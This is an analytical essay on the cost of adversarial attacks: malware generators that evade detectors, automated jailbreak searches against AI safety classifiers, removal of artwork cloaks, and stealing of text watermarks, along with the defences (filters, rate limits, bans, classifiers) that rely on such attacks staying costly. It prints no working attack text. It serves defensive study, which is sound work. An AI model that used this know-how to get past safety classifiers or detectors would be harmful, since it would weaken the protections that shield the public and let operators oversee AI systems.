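In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) described each program by 160 yes-or-no entries that record which system functions it calls. They trained a generator, MalGAN, to alter these descriptions, and tested it on six detectors they had trained themselves. The detectors caught 92% to 96% of malicious test programs before the attack and at most 0.2% afterwards. When the detectors and the generator learned from different programs, the detectors caught at most 2.1% after the attack.

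These results are for lists of numbers that describe programs. Hu and Tan ruled out changes that seemed likely to break a program, but they built no files, so nobody knows how many of the altered lists could describe a working program. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues also objected that the attacker has to know every feature the detector uses, though Hu and Tan had argued that an attacker could discover the features by submitting test files. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), Kawai and colleagues criticized MalGAN for giving the generator and the detector the same list of functions.

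MalGAN also needs the detector to label each new batch of candidates during training. Training used about 32,000 malicious programs and ran for up to 100 passes, which would require roughly 3.2 million labels. In the one case that Hu and Tan plotted, the detection rate levelled off after about 40 passes, or 1.3 million labels. At the 2023 query prices given earlier, those would cost less than $2,000. But a security company might well notice a customer who submits a million variants of known malware.

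### An agent that barely beat chance

Anderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to edit real Windows files. The agent made up to ten changes to each file, and after each one it learned only whether the detector still flagged the file. It therefore still did a short search for each file. The detector used decision trees and was trained on 100,000 files. The table shows how often the agent got past it on up to 200 new files of each kind, and how often random changes did.

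| Files | Trained agent | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a family of viruses | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a family of adware | 19% | 18% |

Differences of one to three percentage points on so few files could be luck. Even if they are real, they save few queries compared with the number used in training, when each agent made 50,000 changes and queried the detector after each one. If every ransomware file used all ten of its queries, random changes needed about 111 queries per success and the agent about 83. At 28 fewer queries per success, the agent would need 1,800 successes, or 15,000 ransomware files, to save as many queries as its training used. On the mixed malware it would need more than 100,000 files.

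Some of the evasive files were also broken. Anderson and colleagues had chosen changes that should have been harmless to any program, but when they ran ten of the evasive files from the mixed set, only eight worked properly. At that rate, the agent's 24% evasion rate would fall to about 19%, although ten files are too few for a reliable estimate.

Retraining the detector on evasive ransomware lowered the agent's success rate from 12% to 8%. This result is hard to interpret because the detector may have learned to spot the editing software instead of the malware. Anderson and colleagues warn that their software left recognizable marks in the files. The marks also suggest a weakness of generators. If every file from one generator carries the same marks, a defender can block them all with one rule, at least until the attacker removes the marks.

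### Attacks that produced working files

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, and a hardened version of it. They started from 5,330 malicious apps that DREBIN had caught and 4,108 that the hardened version had caught, and made an evasive version of every app their software could process. Their 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software failed. They installed and ran each altered app on a simulated phone. This shows that the app starts but doesn't fully test whether it can still do harm. They assumed complete knowledge of the detector, so the attack didn't need queries to learn how the detector works.

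Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter, and none took more than about 33 minutes. At 100 seconds each, one machine could alter 864 apps a day. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat. Their attack does part of its preparation once and reuses it for every app until the detector changes substantially, but it works out the changes for each app separately. Working out those changes faster would help an attacker little, because editing the app takes most of the time.

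*Single-Shot Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Malware Detectors* (Hu, Ebrahimi and Chen, 2021) tested MalGPT, a generator that used no information about the detector's internals, needed no queries during training and had one attempt per file. MalGPT got 24.5% of 6,307 malicious files past the detector MalConv, counting only those that an automated check judged functional. Four other methods got between 1.3% and 15.9% past it under the same one-attempt limit. An attacker using MalGPT would fail about three times for every success.

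### Reusing one set of changes

Instead of using a generator, an attacker might apply the same changes to every file, like the universal patterns for photographs. This has worked less well against malware detectors. *StratDef* (2022) describes a defence that switches strategically between several models. Its accuracy mostly stayed above 90% on 1,541 attacks from one collection of malware and 2,217 from another, all using changes that recurred across several programs. Most of the other defences in the test were hardly affected either. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) also found that reused changes got past most switching defences much less often than other attacks did, though DeepMTD and MTDeep did worse than the other defences.

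But both studies found their reused changes by searching the output of other attacks for sets that happened to recur. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead optimized their patterns to work on as many photographs as possible. An attacker who did the same for malware might do better than these tests suggest.

### What checking costs

*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) lists 11 earlier studies, seven of which had not tested whether the attack preserved the program's function. The usual test is to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. Testing this way takes time, and some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox.

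If making a candidate costs g, checking it costs v, a share w of candidates work, and a share p of those get past the detector, the cost of a usable file, leaving out training, is

(g + v) / (w × p).

The 2023 comparison study reports that one generator, GAPGAN, made a file in under 20 milliseconds and always got past MalConv. Suppose an equally fast generator is used against a harder detector, with w at 0.8 and p at 0.24, and each check takes two minutes. A usable file then takes about ten and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent on checking. A search that took two minutes to produce each candidate, with the same checks and success rates, would take about 21 minutes. The generator produces candidates 6,000 times as fast as the search but only halves the total time.

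*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* shows that attackers can amortize the checking as well. It tests each kind of change once, on harmless programs, by comparing three sandbox runs before the change with three after it. Changes that pass need no further checks, so v falls almost to zero. However, changes that passed individually may still clash when combined, or one may fail on an unusually built file, as seems to have happened to Anderson and colleagues. Checking therefore makes an attack take more work, but probably not permanently.

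### Public detectors and commercial products

The next table shows how several attacks on Windows files performed against EMBER and commercial antivirus products. AMG is the attack from *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*. The figures for AMG and MalwareTotal come from a review in Košťál and Jureček (2026), *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. The MAB-Malware figures come from the 2023 comparison study, and *MERLIN* (2022) reports its own.

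| Attack | EMBER | Commercial antivirus | Did it attack the product directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 74% | 32% to 48% | Yes |
| MERLIN | 74% | 70% | Yes |
| MalwareTotal | 99% | 93% and 99% | Yes |
| AMG | 54% | 2% on average | No |

Attackers evaded commercial products far more often when they could work against the product itself. Files that MAB-Malware made to evade one public detector also evaded another more than 80% of the time, but they evaded commercial antivirus at most 7% of the time. AMG's learned strategy did worse against commercial products than random changes, which succeeded 12% of the time. If a generator needs separate training for each product, the work of each training run is spread over fewer files, and each product's maker has a chance to notice the training.

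Košťál and Jureček also ran five attack tools themselves on tens of thousands of malicious files and kept the best version of each file. These versions evaded EMBER for 98% of the files it had originally caught in one collection and 92% in another. But most of the ten leading antivirus products tested largely resisted the attacks, as did a 2025 successor to EMBER. The successor caught 97.6% of the unaltered files in the first collection, while the 2018 version caught 42.1%. A high success rate against the older detector is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do now.

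They did not test whether the files still ran, but they found that one tool had returned 502 files unchanged and had often produced the same output for different inputs, in 2,475 cases altogether. They replaced those files. A study that measured only evasion could have counted some of them as successes.

### A program that still works still misbehaves

All of these attacks change how a file looks while trying to preserve what it does. A behavioural detector watches what a program does as it runs, such as which files it opens and which other programs it starts. An edit that preserves the program's behaviour also preserves the evidence the detector uses. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, a change passes only if at least two of three records of the program's behaviour stay about 95% the same. The more closely the altered file's behaviour matches the original's, the less the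 alteration should help it evade a behavioural detector.

To evade a behavioural detector, an attacker has to alter the program's actions, and some of those actions are the point of the attack. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt files at some stage. But behavioural detectors still make mistakes. Anderson and colleagues cite an attack by Rosenberg and colleagues on detectors that read the sequence of a program's system calls. The attack succeeded every time without changing what the malware did. A behavioural detector also acts later than a static one, perhaps after some of the damage is done.

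Many of the results for commercial antivirus come from VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through dozens of products. Košťál and Jureček point out that the versions there may lack features that customers have, such as behavioural analysis on the maker's servers. A file that gets past a product on VirusTotal may therefore be caught by the same product on a customer's computer.

### Outflank's $1,600 model

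In 2025, the security company Outflank attacked Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which combines both kinds of detection. Outflank announced a talk by its researcher Kyle Avery about a 7-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to write evasive malware. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* reports that the work took three months and cost around $1,600. ITC.ua's *AI has learned to write malicious code that bypasses Microsoft Defender* puts the cost at $1,500 and reports that the model could bypass the product completely in about 8% of cases.

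The $1,600 leaves out most of the fixed cost. If a specialist's time is worth $10,000 a month, three months of work add $30,000, for a total of $31,600. That is $3,160 per success over ten successes and $31.60 over a thousand. If the same specialist could write an evasive program by hand in a week, at about $2,500, the model would become cheaper at the 13th success, ignoring the small cost of running it.

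Almost anyone could find $1,600. A novice's difficulty would be the three months of expert work, unless somebody sold or published the finished model.

At 8% per attempt, a success takes 12.5 attempts on average, and 28 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one.

### When somebody notices the failures

Those 12.5 attempts include 11.5 failures, and each one may raise an alert. Suppose that every failed attempt leads the defender to shut the attacker out with probability r. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

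p / (p + (1 − p) × r).

When p is 8% and the defender reacts to every failure, the attacker gets one attempt and has an 8% chance of success. The chance rises to 15% if the defender reacts to half of the failures, and to 90% if the defender reacts to one in a hundred. A slow search whose files succeed 90% of the time has a 95% chance against the defender who reacts to half of the failures. An attacker facing an alert defender might therefore pay a lot for the search even if the generator were free.

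The attacker would prefer to test files on another copy of the product and send the victim only those that pass. The 8% success rate then matters much less, because most failures waste only computing time. But the victim's product may have different settings or a newer update, and the attacker's copy may report suspicious files to its maker, who can then protect every customer. A low success rate gives less protection the more closely the attacker can reproduce the victim's defences.

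There is little sign that criminals have solved this problem with trained generators, and many may have simpler methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre described the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 as easy to detect.

### The price of a working, undetected file

The most useful figure would be the total cost per file that runs, still does what the original did, and stays undetected. The total should include training, skilled labour, queries, checks and failed attempts. Few studies count labour. One exception is *LLMalMorph* (2025), which used language models to write variants of ten malicious programs and set out to measure human effort alongside evasion and preserved function.

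As with images and language models, a fair test would give a search the same total budget as the generator. For malware, the evaluator would also need current commercial products with behavioural monitoring switched on. The evaluator should retest the same generator after a week, a month and several months of updates, and record the resources each repair takes.

Such a test would be hard to run because commercial products can change during it and their makers reveal little about how they work. Updating a detector can also weaken it. In another experiment, Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labeled "harmless" to a detector's training data. When these files made up just 0.5% of the data, the share of attacks that got past the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A maker that retrains on new files without checking their labels could therefore make a generator more effective.

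## Which deployed defences depend on attacks staying costly

A defence depends on attacks staying costly if it would stop working once attackers could produce new attacks for almost nothing. Most defences now used around AI models depend on this to some degree, but they raise different costs, and a trained generator lowers only some of them.

| Defence | What it makes costly | What remains if a new attack costs almost nothing |
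|---|---|---|
| Filters for unnatural text | Finding attacks that read like ordinary language | Protection against gibberish |
| Rate limits and query-pattern detection | Searching on the target itself | Some protection against many retries, little against attacks that work at once |
| Account bans and identity checks | Each failed attempt | Most of it, if attacks often fail and accounts are hard to replace |
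| Input and output classifiers | Finding a working jailbreak | Blocking of familiar attacks, and warnings from failed ones |
| Protective cloaks on artwork | Sorting or cleaning scraped pictures | Protection against people who don't bother to clean them |
| Watermarks | Removing the mark without spoiling the content | Labels on content whose makers don't mind a label |
| Certified robustness | Nothing, since no small enough change works | All of it, within the stated limits |
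| Withheld capabilities and vetted access | Obtaining a trusted user's access | All of it where the capability is truly absent |

### Filters for unnatural text

Many search attacks produce strings of apparent nonsense. A filter can catch these by their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

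perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token had a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, and 5,000 if every token had a 1 in 5,000 chance. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

A filter that blocks unnatural text lets readable jailbreaks through, so it protects a model only while those are hard to find. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that weak search methods gave defences like this one an advantage. A year later, Paulus and colleagues trained a generator that wrote readable additions to prompts in a second or two, so the attacker now does the long computation needed for readability only once, during training.

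A perplexity filter is still worth running because it needs little computation and stops the nonsense strings that older generators such as AmpleGCG produce. A stricter filter would add little, since readable attacks can have about the same perplexity as honest requests, and it would start to block misspelt messages and lists of part numbers.

### Rate limits and the traces of a search

An attacker who searches for an adversarial input by querying the target sends many inputs that differ only slightly. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of the finished attack. Their defence converts each image into a short list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. It then measures the average distance between a new image's list and the k closest lists from the same account's earlier images. A very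 small average suggests that the account is being used for a search.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) compares compact fingerprints of the pictures and rejects near-duplicates. In Li and colleagues' tests, it detected all eight search attacks, often after a handful of queries. These defences openly depend on the attacker having to search by querying the target. A year later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* used adaptive searches to raise attack success rates against such detectors from almost zero to almost 100% in several tests, for a few extra dollars in queries.

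Rate limits cap how many queries an account can make, whatever the queries look like. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search whose only feedback was whether a company's classifier blocked each input. Against Anthropic's classifiers, it used about 660,000 queries. If each account could make 1,000 queries a day, that search would take one account nearly two years, or 22 accounts a month. An attack generator that needs 100 attempts per request would use a tenth of one account's daily allowance for each request.

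Both defences lose their signal when the attacker searches for an attack outside the operator's system. If an attack from a privately trained generator works at the first attempt, the operator sees a single query with nothing suspicious before it. But most generators need retries, and an operator who compares messages can look for a cluster of, say, a hundred that all ask for the same thing. The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring across many interactions because it found that its search was hard to stop with defences that judge each interaction separately.

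### Account bans and identity checks

Bans put a price on failure. Suppose a jailbreak attempt succeeds with probability p, the operator notices every failure and closes an account after f failures, and a new account costs a. The average cost of bans per success is then

((1 − p) / p) × (a / f).

If 4.4% of attempts succeed, an attacker fails about 22 times per success. If accounts cost $5 each and close after 10 failures, each success costs about $11 in accounts. An identity check that raises the price of an account to $500 brings the cost per success to nearly $1,100, even if the attack generator is free.

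Under the formula, an attacker can also reduce the bill by failing less often. At a success rate of 50%, the same $500 accounts add only $50 per success. A ban therefore becomes weaker if the generator gets more accurate, but not if it only produces samples faster.

The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues counts bans and identity checks as time that attackers lose. There is less evidence for real companies. The UK AI Security Institute searched for an attack on Anthropic's classifiers using accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. It spent about $330 on queries. If half of the 660,000 queries had raised flags and every 100 flags had closed a $5 account, the Institute would also have lost 3,300 accounts worth $16,500, or 50 times what it spent on queries.

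Banning people at the first flag would ban innocent users, because classifiers also flag harmless requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 of them a month will get a false flag every two months on average. People who work close to a forbidden subject will get many more. The more false flags a classifier produces, the more failed attacks the operator has to tolerate before closing an account.

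Identity checks also have to work. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Recognizing a banned customer who returns under another name is a different problem, but both require knowing who is behind an account. Resellers such as Kriminal.ai make this harder because the AI company never deals with their customers.

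### Classifiers that read the conversation

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's output. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The main automated test used 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

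With the classifiers in place, an attacker sending those prompts would go from about six successes per failure to 22 failures per success. The extra failures matter even if attempts are free, because each one is a warning the operator can act on. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

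The 4.4% figure is for prompts prepared in advance, and people who can adjust to a defence are a harder test. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. The four shared $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours.

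The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in.

Anthropic says it relies on jailbreaks taking effort to find. In 2025 it wrote that the few that get past its classifiers take far more effort to discover, and it made a similar claim about Fable 5. The cost of finding one has already fallen sharply in one respect. The UK AI Security Institute's $330 search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers without human attempts to learn from. A second search, which took about $210 and 800,000 queries, did the same for the input classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5.

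These searches are also a form of amortization, because each produced one piece of text that worked on harmful questions the search had not used. Graders scored each answer by the share of specific technical details it contained. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic additional prompting. The average score against OpenAI's system was 75.6%.

The $330 doesn't include months of research. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute has withheld some details and released no code or attack text, so a novice would still have to do most of the initial research. Both companies have since added countermeasures specific to this attack.

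### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement. A probe, which is a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, checks every conversation with almost no extra computation. It passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The table shows four systems the team tested. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

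| System | Computation compared with the first | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying its final system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to computation, clearly less than before. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system would have refused only 0.05% of requests.

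The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row is based on a single weakness. At the rate for the earlier classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person are usually related, which makes the evidence weaker.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the programme had found one for the third system in the table either, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A better-equipped group may therefore find jailbreaks that a bounty programme's participants miss.

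Classifiers also protect a model even when jailbreaks are easy to find, because disguising a request well enough to get past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the form that two jailbreaks required, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A generator that made jailbreaks easy to find would not restore the lost accuracy unless it found a disguise that did less damage. The large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that such disguises exist.

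Developers protect some subjects more than others. Davies reports that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that more capable models were hardly more resistant than less capable ones. The extra time comes from the work developers put into protecting particular subjects.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Soon after, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

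A separate report had greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone.

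Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to a weaker model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The company admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, but doesn't say how many.

Anthropic's own tests suggest the bypass was minor. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

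The 99% figure is for the technique that prompted the export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). It isn't a general success rate, and it doesn't show how the classifier would cope with a generator that produces many different techniques.

Suppose a generator divides its output equally among 50 techniques, each of which works 10% of the time. If the new classifier blocks 99% of attempts that use one technique but doesn't affect the others, the generator's overall success rate falls only from 10% to 9.8%. If the classifier has learned to recognize a feature that all 50 techniques share, the rate could fall to 0.1%. The published figure is consistent with both outcomes.

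A developer could find out which is closer by training the classifier on some of a generator's output and testing it on the rest. The rapid-response experiments by Peng and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since a fix often carried over to altered versions of the same strategy. A developer can also estimate how much variety it has yet to see. By a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is about

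(number of families seen exactly once) / (number of attacks seen).

If a developer has recorded 200 successful attacks and 30 of them are each the only example of their family, about 15% of further attacks from the same source will belong to families the developer has never seen. The estimate does not cover attackers who keep their methods secret.

Varied attacks can also lead to more false alarms. If each fix made the classifier block another 0.02% of harmless requests, 50 fixes would block 1% of them. At some point users would object, and the developer would have to loosen the classifier or retrain it to draw finer distinctions. Bounties help developers find attack techniques, but developers still have to turn each report into a fix that covers more than the reported example.

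### Cloaks on artwork

Artists defend their work with cloaks, which are faint adversarial patterns they add to a picture before publishing it, so that an AI model trained on the picture learns the wrong thing. Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes an artist's style harder to copy. Nightshade, from the same group, tries to corrupt what the model learns about a subject, so that someone who asks for a cow might get a car. The attacker here is anyone who wants to train on the picture anyway.

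Nightshade's makers say openly that they rely on cost. They aim to make training on unlicensed pictures very expensive, not necessarily to break the models (Marketplace interview, 2024). Corrupting a model usually takes close to 20% of its training data, but Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that a modest number of altered pictures can matter because the pictures of any one subject make up only a tiny part of that data.

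An attacker can do most of the work of defeating a cloaking tool in advance by training a model. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used the public cloaking tools to produce as many examples as needed, then trained a model to recognize and remove the added pattern. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. A single model could recognize the output of several tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the regularity of the patterns, which are simpler than the pictures under them and resemble one another.

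Suppose a company has scraped a billion pictures, 1% of them cloaked, and pays $2 an hour for a processor. If cleaning takes one second per picture, cleaning them all costs about $560,000. If a detector first checks each picture in a hundredth of a second, the company spends about $5,600 on checking and another $5,600 on cleaning the cloaked ones. The total of about $11,000 would be a small expense for a company that can afford to train on a billion pictures.

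If a company detects and discards every cloaked picture, it no longer trains on the artist's work, which is much of what the artist wanted. The protection fails when the company can remove the cloak and train on the picture.

The LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research, so other attackers can't automatically reuse its training. But later work needed no special training. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* that ordinary picture-editing models can remove many protective patterns. The companies that built those models for other purposes have in effect paid the fixed cost of the attack. Four of the paper's eight case studies, which covered six protection schemes in total, compared ordinary models with specialized removal tools, including LightShed. The ordinary models did better in all four. Larger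 and newer models removed more.

An artist can't update the protective cloak on a picture that someone has already downloaded, whereas a software company can replace a weak classifier for all its customers at once. Pleimling and colleagues write that the defender has only one chance. They tried to make two protection schemes resist their own removal method by building the method into the schemes, and failed both times. People have downloaded the protection tools Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

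### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets somebody check later where a text or picture came from. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a widely studied method for text. Before each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model favours the green ones. A checker who has the key counts the green words. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and g of the T words in a text are green, the checker calculates

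z = (g − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words. If it contains 140, the z-score is about 5.7, and a score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts. If somebody rewrites the text and leaves 110 green words, the z-score drops to 1.4, which is too low to show that the text was watermarked.

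Rewriting watermarked text by hand takes time, but a language model can do it quickly. An attacker can also study the watermark once and reuse what they learn. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent under $50 on queries to learn enough about a model's watermark to remove it from new texts or forge it in others, with an average success rate of over 80%. They could reuse what they learned because many texts shared one key, much as many websites shared one prime in the Logjam case. An operator can use several keys, but the checker must then test each text against all of them, which creates more chances of a false match.

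Image watermarks are similarly vulnerable. Pleimling and colleagues removed several kinds with ordinary editing models. VINE, which hides its signal in the broad, slowly varying parts of an image, resisted removal better, and they consider this approach promising. But an even simpler edit that hardly changed the image destroyed VINE's watermark.

Designers usually describe watermarks by the edits they survive rather than the effort needed to remove them. If removal took no effort, a watermark would still identify content from people who don't mind it being labelled, which is useful for keeping machine-written text out of training data. But it would be little help against forgers, who could remove it, and a missing watermark would be no evidence that a person made the content.

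### Defences that don't rely on the search

A certified classifier comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter its answer. Making attacks cheaper doesn't weaken the proof, because there is nothing within the limit for a generator to find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such guarantees by classifying many noisy copies of a picture and taking the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up, the answer can't change within a distance of

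R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. The classifier can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a small, stated chance of error.

Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet photographs under any change within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by only a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The universal patterns by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues moved values by up to 10 steps.

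A certified defence is proven to hold for every input in a small region, but not outside it. Dunn and colleagues showed this limit by generating entirely new digits. Language models are harder to certify because researchers have not agreed which changes to a request the proof should cover. Assistants that settle their plans before reading untrusted text come closest to certification.

A developer can also withhold a capability, since a jailbreak can't make a model do something it is unable to do. But much of what companies describe as withholding relies on a classifier. When Fable 5 gets a forbidden biology question, the classifier sends it to Opus 5, which is less skilled at biology. Jailbreaking Opus 5 can't produce an answer that requires Fable 5's skill. Fable 5 still has that skill, though, and an attacker might get past the classifier to use it.

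A very broad classifier makes dangerous questions harder to disguise. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An attacker then had to hide that a question was about biology at all, which is usually harder than making a dangerous question look like ordinary research. But the classifier also blocked harmless questions from students and doctors. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed it, which cut these mistaken blocks by about 85% in its tests. The classifier still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

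Vetted access restricts some capabilities to approved users. Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". An attack generator can't produce a verified identity or an employer's authorization. An attacker could still steal a trusted user's account or bribe its owner, but more efficient searching doesn't reduce the effort that takes. Many legitimate researchers have to wait while the developer checks them.

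### Ways to make attacks costly again

A defender who can't stop generators may still be able to raise the cost of using them. Frequent updates do this by shortening a generator's useful life. If each update forced attackers to repeat the institute's $330 search, daily updates would add 33 cents per request for a reseller with 1,000 requests a day, but $110 for an attacker with three.

The evidence on whether updates stop attacks is mixed. AmpleGCG worked very well on Llama 2 but failed on Llama 3. Glaze's makers released version 2.1 in response to earlier removal methods, but *GLEAN* (2024) trained a remover on the new version and reported promising results. The UK AI Security Institute warns that better classifiers alone may not stop its search for attacks, because the attacker can run it again on the new classifier. Updates work best where rebuilding the attack takes scarce skill or loses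 the attacker many accounts.

Varying a classifier between deployments, like adding a salt to each password, is meant to make an attacker repeat the work for each target. If every customer had a slightly different classifier, an attack developed on one account might fail on another. There is some evidence for this from malware, where files made to evade one public detector rarely evaded commercial products. But Limbach and colleagues' generator transferred well from an older open model to a commercial one.

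A website can easily create a new salt for every account, but a developer has to train and test each classifier, so it might have only 20. An attacker whose method beats only one of the 20 can open accounts until one uses that classifier, which multiplies the work by about 20 on average. The weakest of the 20 also needs to be good enough, because attackers will look for it.

Variety within one system is easier to arrange. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the external classifier were less similar than those of two external classifiers, and that the combination caught more attacks than either did alone. The probe also depends on the internal activity of a private model, which an attacker can't reproduce on an open one. But every customer gets the same combination, so once someone beats it, the same attack works everywhere.

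Penalties for failure have the most direct effect because they apply to each use, so the attacker can't spread them over a million requests. The 3,300 lost accounts in the earlier example would raise the cost of rebuilding from the institute's $330 for the search to $16,830, or almost $17 per use for the reseller with 1,000 requests between updates. Adding bans to updates thus raises the price about fiftyfold. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues during preliminary experiments, a sign that companies do act on suspicious traffic.

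But penalties work only if the operator can see the failures and the customer has something to lose. A criminal with stolen accounts loses little, and someone running an open model on private hardware has no account to close. Davies reports that open models were also about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.
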